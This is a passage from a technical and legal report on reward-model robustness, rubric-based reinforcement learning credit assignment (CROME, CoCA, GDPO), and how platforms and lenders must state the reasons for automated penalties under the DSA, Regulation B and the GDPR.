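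where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. All three used Gemma-2-9B and judged answers in pairs. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
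|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench after harmless changes to the text | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to permitted features, because the researchers never told the model to ignore length.

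CROME's advantage was smaller in other tests. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each answer separately, it beat RRM by only 2.0 points on RewardBench and scored 3.3 points lower on the harder chat questions. On RewardBench 2, it scored lower than RRM on maths, following precise instructions and staying focused. It also did worse on two of the 23 kinds of harmless change, losing 31 points on one that appends code.

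CROME makes it more likely that a penalty depends on something relevant, but the model still returns a single score with no breakdown. The LLM also chooses which attributes are relevant, and its choices may not match a platform's rules. A platform could adapt the method by writing its own pairs. It could label a polite reply as better than a demeaning one, and two replies that differ only in permitted swearing as a tie. CROME doesn't edit irrelevant features directly, on the assumption that nobody knows them all, but a platform knows what its own rules permit.

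### What separation does to accuracy

Separate verdicts might make a scorer less accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways for an LLM to grade open-ended answers:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the judge decides each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
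- **Criteria decomposition:** another LLM splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Metaprompting:** an LLM rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

They measured each method's average distance from expert scores, as a percentage of the scale. These are the errors for the single rubric and for whichever of the first two alternatives they tested on each dataset:

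| Dataset | Alternative | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Decomposition | 13.4 → 13.6 | 12.9 → 16.7 | 13.6 → 18.0 |
| Harmful responses | Decomposition | 9.8 → 23.5 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 13.3 → 38.7 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 12.0 → 14.4 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 26.3 → 15.5 |
| DNA-ordering tasks | List of items | 3.8 → 8.6 | 10.5 → 13.1 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

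The first number in each cell is for the single rubric, which Dev and colleagues recommend as the default. Metaprompting and prompt optimisation also often did worse. For example, metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error on harmful responses to 43.6%.

Decomposition changed several things at once, so its results don't show that separate verdicts are less accurate. An LLM wrote the subcriteria, and an algorithm fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples. The list of items is a better test. It reduced the error for the two smaller models on the biology answers, where experts had already written up to 22 items per question, but increased it for every model on the DNA tasks. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The judge models are also old, and none of them used reasoning.

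In the studies of newer judges by Mikhailov and colleagues and by Rao and Callison-Burch, scoring each criterion separately usually made little difference to accuracy. A platform with clearly separate rules can therefore probably give each rule its own verdict without losing much accuracy. Splitting up a rubric is riskier when it is a general description of quality, so the platform could score a sample of outputs both ways and have experts review the cases where the results differ.

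### How gains and losses cancel in training

When developers use a scorer to train another model, they usually don't carry its record of separate verdicts into the training. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In a simple version, a reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes every token in a reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

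Suppose the rubric has two equally weighted criteria, respect and accuracy, and the model writes two replies:

| Reply | Respect | Accuracy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite but false | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: accurate but demeaning | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The log correctly records one fault in each reply, but the model learns nothing from either because each reply's gain on one criterion cancels its loss on the other.

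If a third reply, C, is both false and demeaning, it gets a reward of 0 and the average falls to 0.33. A and B then each get an advantage of 0.17, so training now makes every part of reply B more likely, including the demeaning remark that the scorer penalised.

Rubric-grounded reinforcement learning, which Bhattarai and colleagues presented in May 2026, scores each criterion separately but adds up the scores before training. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents and gave each question 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A judge that could see the source passage scored replies from Llama-3.1-8B, which could not see it. After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks. However, the training applied the same advantage to every token, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria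 are separated in the measurement but not in the optimiser.

They argue that scoring several criteria still helps by averaging out the judge's errors. If each criterion score has independent errors with variance τ², the variance of the total is

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}$$

With weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, this is about a third of τ². But errors that the criteria share don't average out, and the halo effect produces shared errors. Their judge also scored the whole rubric in one call, so the criteria could interfere with each other.

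### Giving credit by criterion and by token

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, address the cancellation directly. Their method, which came out in October, calculates a separate credit for each criterion:

$$\text{credit}_{ij} = \frac{p_j}{P}\,\big(m_{ij} - \bar m_j\big)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if reply i meets criterion j and 0 if not, $\bar m_j$ is the group's average on criterion j, $p_j$ is the points that criterion is worth, and P is the total of the positive points. In the group of three, reply B gets (1 − 0.33)/2 = +0.33 for accuracy and (0 − 0.33)/2 = −0.17 for respect. These add up to the same 0.17 as before.

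CoCA then distributes each credit across the reply's tokens. It runs the model over the reply twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the criterion added, and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token. A larger change suggests the token is more relevant to the criterion, so that token gets more of the credit. The average credit over the reply stays the same.

Suppose the first half of reply B states the facts and the second half contains the demeaning remark. If the relevant half gets 1.6 times the average credit and the other half gets 0.4 times, the result is

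| Part of reply B | Accuracy | Respect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.33 × 1.6 = +0.53 | −0.17 × 0.4 = −0.07 | +0.47 |
| Demeaning remark | 0.33 × 0.4 = +0.13 | −0.17 × 1.6 = −0.27 | −0.13 |

Training now makes the facts more likely and the remark less likely.

This kind of conflict is common. During standard training, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to at least one criterion's credit in 54.6% of medical replies and 50.4% of scientific ones. The rates are high partly because the rubrics were long, averaging about 7.5 criteria.

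Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with CoCA and with seven other methods, and tested the results on seven medical and scientific benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 55.3%, standard rubric training 60.3%, and CoCA 64.5%. They also checked what happened to individual criteria:

| | Standard training | CoCA |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: unmet criteria that became met | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Medicine: met criteria that became unmet | 10.8% | 8.6% |
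| Science: unmet criteria that became met | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Science: met criteria that became unmet | 9.5% | 7.6% |

Further tests support the explanation that directing credit to the right tokens matters. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the token weights, the average fell to 53.1%, lower than before training. When they used the same token weights for every criterion, it was 61.7%. They also had GPT-6 Astra mark the words relevant to a criterion in 1,000 examples. The model's predictions changed more at those words than elsewhere in 98.8% of the examples, although in about half of them the change was less than twice as large.

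CoCA redistributes credit for only the two criteria with the largest credits in each reply, so the extra calculations added just 3.8% to the time per training step. The gain over standard training was 3.4 points when a different judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded the same answers. With Olmo3-7B as the trained model, the gain was only 1.3 points.

CoCA depends on correct verdicts from the judge, and in the benchmark tests the judge scored all the criteria in one call. If a judge fails a reply on respect because of permitted swearing, CoCA will probably assign the negative credit to the swear words. The trained model would then learn the judge's mistake more efficiently than it would from a single overall advantage.

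### Normalising each reward before adding

Another method changes how the rewards are combined. Many versions of GRPO divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. In a group of two replies where one meets neither of two criteria, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other reply meets one criterion or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the other reply meets both.

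GDPO doesn't solve the problem of replies A and B, however. Their normalised scores are +0.71 and −0.71 for respect, and −0.71 and +0.71 for accuracy, so both totals are still zero. The same happens whenever two yes-or-no rewards are equally weighted and every reply has a total of 1, because a reply that scores 1 on one reward scores 0 on the other, and its normalised scores cancel out. GDPO therefore can't preserve differences between such replies, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does.

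Normalising each criterion's rewards separately, as GDPO does, can help when the totals aren't all the same. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a version of GDPO to image captions, proves that adding the rewards before normalising hides trade-offs that separate normalisation can preserve. Suppose one of four replies meets only the respect criterion, two meet only the accuracy criterion, and one meets neither. The first three have equal total rewards, but GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37, before a final rescaling. The first reply gets more credit because fewer replies met the respect criterion. A rule's influence on training therefore depends on how often the group breaks it, as well as on its weight in the rubric.

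In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format in 80.7% and 76.3% of cases respectively. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, was 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, both below the 55.4% it scored before training. Some of the shortening had made the model's answers less accurate.

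Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the model the length reward only if its answer was correct worked better. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weights in a rubric therefore poorly predict what a model will learn when some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

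*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts to use GDPO and its variants, none of which beat a simpler method that gave the secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. The book attributes this to normalising every reward, which weakened the signal for correctness. But one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against GDPO in general.

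Even when GDPO works well, it gives each reply only one number. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, adds a second step that spreads this number unevenly over the tokens. Every token in a reply still gets credit of the same sign, so the method can't reinforce the facts in reply B while suppressing the remark.

Developers can find out what a model has learned about a rule by having it answer the same prompts before and after training and comparing the verdicts on each criterion, as Zhu and colleagues did. They should also count permitted features, such as swearing, in both sets of replies. If the rubric doesn't mention swearing but the trained model swears much less, they can check whether removing only the swear words from a reply changes any of the judge's verdicts.

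## Reporting the reason for a penalty

After an auditor works out what a penalty depended on, the platform still has to explain the penalty to the person affected. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) specifies what a service must tell users when it removes or restricts their content. Two other laws address in more detail what counts as a reason: Regulation B, which covers refused credit in the United States, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the EU Court of Justice interpreted it in 2025.

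### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

Article 17 applies to all hosting services, so it would cover the forum. A service that removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. Under the text that the Council of the EU published, the statement has to include at least:

- the restriction, with its territory and duration where relevant
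- the facts and circumstances relied on
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the legal or contractual ground relied on, and why the content falls under it
- the ways to contest the decision.

The information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. A notice saying only that the forum comment "broke our community guidelines" would not meet this standard, because it doesn't identify the rule or which part of the comment broke it. It would be much better to name the nationality rule and quote the demeaning remark.

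The text refers to "the" ground relied on and gives no instruction for cases with several grounds. On a natural reading, the platform has to name every ground it relied on, but not others it could have relied on. If a moderator removes a comment for an insult and never considers whether it is also a threat, naming one rule seems to be enough. But if a classifier flags the comment only because it contains both an insult and a threat, naming one rule leaves out part of the ground.

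### How specific the published reasons are

The DSA duty still applies in late 2026. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, the DSA Transparency Database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 1.49 billion statements in its first 100 days, 353 million of them from eight social media platforms. Most of the decisions seem to be automated. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that they enforced the vast majority automatically.

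The database leaves out the content itself for privacy reasons, so researchers can measure how specific a stated reason is, but they can't check whether it was correct, let alone whether it was faithful.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms and not on a law. Such statements can still be specific, since the forum's nationality rule is also part of its terms. The paper sometimes treats the figure as the share of statements in a catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", but the ground and the category are separate fields.

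The category field is a bigger problem for attribution. Platforms must choose exactly one of 17 categories, so a comment removed for both an insult and a threat gets a single label. The official descriptions also overlap. For example, age restrictions appear under both the catch-all category and the protection of minors. Platforms can add detail in optional fields but seldom do, according to earlier studies summarised by Ranucci and colleagues.

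Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the written rules of 31 large services into the categories. The catch-all received 21.4% of the 6,225 assignments, more than any other category. But a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 30% of the model's assignments overall, and with only 12% of its assignments to the catch-all. The overlap in the official descriptions is therefore better evidence.

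In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.52 billion statements from major social media platforms over 20 months and concluded that the database falls short of its objectives. According to Ranucci and colleagues, Groesch and Birrer's team found that nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined the wording of 25 statements from 25 platforms. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the results. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule; a stricter reading raised this to 24. Of the 18, 15 repeated the ground or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but didn't identify what in the item had broken it.

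Only one statement passed on both readings. It covered the removal of a browser extension for requesting two permissions that the extension didn't use, and it named both permissions. Listing every rule that might apply is no substitute for finding out which one did. Another statement listed five possible reasons, and its keyword field pointed to one of them, that the content wasn't in German, but a different field recorded the language as German.

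The sample has one statement per platform, and 23 of the 25 are from a single day, so it can't show what share of all statements are this vague. Users may also have received fuller notices than the database shows. For example, the database has no field for appeal routes, although Article 17 requires them in the notice.

### Principal reasons under Regulation B

Regulation B is more explicit about multiple reasons. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the rule and publishes it with official comments in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. Under the comments, there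 is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The comments also accept two ways of choosing the reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an applicant scores 44:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
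|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 18 | 30 | 12 | 26 | 8 |
| Income | 17 | 18 | 1 | 26 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 9 | 13 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Payment history is the main reason under the first method, and income is the main reason under the second. Neither method tests whether improving that factor alone would have changed the decision. Raising payment history to the just-passed average would bring the total to only 56, so the lender would still refuse. To reach 60, the applicant would also have to raise length of residence to its just-passed average. A notice that lists payment history and length of residence is accurate, but the applicant can't tell from it that improving only one won't be enough.

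A lender that reviews applications in stages must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant is refused on the score, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. Under the same rule, if the forum's old word filter removed the comment before the classifier ran, the notice would have to cite the swearing, not the insult. Regulation B therefore requires lenders to report what actually caused the refusal, which differs from the *Mt. Healthy* test of whether the decision would have been the same anyway.

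The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. One was about complex algorithms and the other about sample forms. The second had warned lenders using AI not to pick a reason from the CFPB's sample checklist unless it accurately gave the principal reason. The regulation itself still requires specific and accurate reasons, so the withdrawal probably changes little about lenders' duty.

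Further amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, special-purpose credit programmes and discouraging applicants, but none to the notice of reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also still includes the notice requirement.

### Explaining the decision that was actually made

Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, the company later gave her information showing that her credit was very good, although the actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian court asked whether she had a right to check that the decision was based on what the company had told her, which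 is close to asking whether the stated reason was faithful.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company can't just hand over an algorithm. It must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs her interests against the company's.

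According to Mondaq's summary of the judgment, if the actual result differs from the one the person was told, the company must explain the actual result. An explanation that fits only the reported score would therefore not be enough.

The suggestion about changed data is essentially a but-for test. If a low income and a missed payment were each enough for a refusal, changing only one would not reverse it, so the company would also need to report what happens when both change.

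The GDPR right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Removing one forum comment may not qualify, though closing an account that someone depends on for income might.

This right could still change. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under that position, organisations could treat an access request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention" (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). But talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the judgment still applies for now (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

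### The ground relied on and the feature that mattered

These duties call for different kinds of evidence:

| Duty | What the person must learn | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 17 | The rule and facts relied on, and why the content breaks the rule | The decision log, a test that changes the rule, and a person's reading of the content |
| Regulation B | The principal factors actually considered or scored | The score for each factor, or a test that removes factors alone and together |
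| GDPR after C-203/22 | How the system used the person's data | The decision log, and new scores after changing the data |

With the forum comment at a threshold of 0.40, the insult is both the ground for the penalty and the feature that made the difference. At 0.60, a notice that names the nationality rule would still be correct, because the comment breaks it, but the classifier flagged the comment only because it also contained permitted swearing. Regulation B's standard would require the forum to disclose the swearing. Article 17 has no equivalent sentence, although the swearing is arguably one of the facts relied on.

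The forum can resolve this by asking a moderator to judge the insult without considering the swearing. If the moderator upholds the removal, the forum issues a new decision based on the nationality rule. This review fits the appeal process because the DSA already requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints at all but the smallest platforms.

The forum shouldn't quietly replace the old reason with the new one. Brandes draws on a principle of US administrative law that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not add new ones. That law doesn't bind the forum, but the practice is sensible. The forum should keep the original notice on file and record the later finding separately, with its date.

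A complete record can still give a false reason. Brandes wrote a false record of a labelling decision that changed a dissenting vote to agreement, and it passed all four of the study's automated checks. An auditor's finding should therefore include the raw scores and cite logs that the people defending the penalty can't edit.

### A model finding

This example uses the invented results from the earlier protocol for the forum comment:

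| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The classifier removed the comment with a score of 0.90, against a threshold of 0.40. The file contains the model version, prompt and settings. |
| Rule named | Rule 1, which forbids demeaning people for their nationality. The finding quotes the remark. |
| Tests run | Five harmless rewordings, five versions without the swearing, five with a neutral remark in place of the insult, and five with both changes. The auditor scored each under the current rules, under an equivalent wording, and with nationality insults allowed, and restored the removed features as a check. |
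| Result | Under the current rules, the classifier flagged all five rewordings and all five versions without swearing. It flagged none with the neutral remark. With nationality insults allowed, it flagged none of the rewordings. The equivalent wording and the restored versions gave consistent results. |
| Finding | The insult triggered the removal under rule 1, and was enough without the swearing. The swearing raised the score by about 0.4, which is a fault for the developers to fix. |
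| Remaining uncertainty | The lowest score without swearing was 0.43, close to the threshold. The auditor did not test the comment's slang. |
| Outside the finding | Whether the remark really breaks rule 1, which a moderator has to judge, and how the classifier treats other comments. |

Five flags out of five is not conclusive, because a classifier that flagged such versions only 55% of the time would still flag all five in about one set out of 20. If the case matters enough, the auditor can write more versions.

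The notice to the member can be much shorter: "Our automated system removed your comment because the remark quoted below demeans people for their nationality, which rule 1 forbids. Swearing is allowed, and the system still flagged the comment when we tested it without the swearing." The notice should then explain how to appeal.

Other findings need different wording:

| Finding | Wording for the member |
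|---|---|
| Two rules jointly | "Your comment contains a threat, which rule 2 forbids, and demeans people for their nationality, which rule 1 forbids. Our system removed it for the two together. In our tests, neither was enough alone." |
| Two rules, either enough | "Your comment breaks rules 1 and 2. Either violation was enough for removal, so changing only one of the passages quoted below will not be enough." |
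| A forbidden and a permitted feature, either enough | "The remark quoted below breaks rule 1 and was enough for removal. Our system would also have flagged your swearing, which we allow. We are correcting this. If you repost without the remark, a moderator will check any new flag." |
| Dependent on a permitted feature | "Our system flagged your comment only because it also contained swearing, which we allow. A moderator has now reviewed the remark quoted below under rule 1 alone and decided that…" |

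The wording for joint violations is suitable only if the policy lets lesser breaches add up. Otherwise, a moderator should confirm each violation separately. In the public database, the forum would still have to choose one category, but it could name both rules in the free-text explanation.

Notices are better without phrases such as "for reasons including rule 1", which fit almost every row of the table and don't tell the member what to change or contest. If the tests were inconclusive, the notice can name the rule the system reported, state that the forum couldn't confirm it was the cause, and give a moderator's own decision with reasons.
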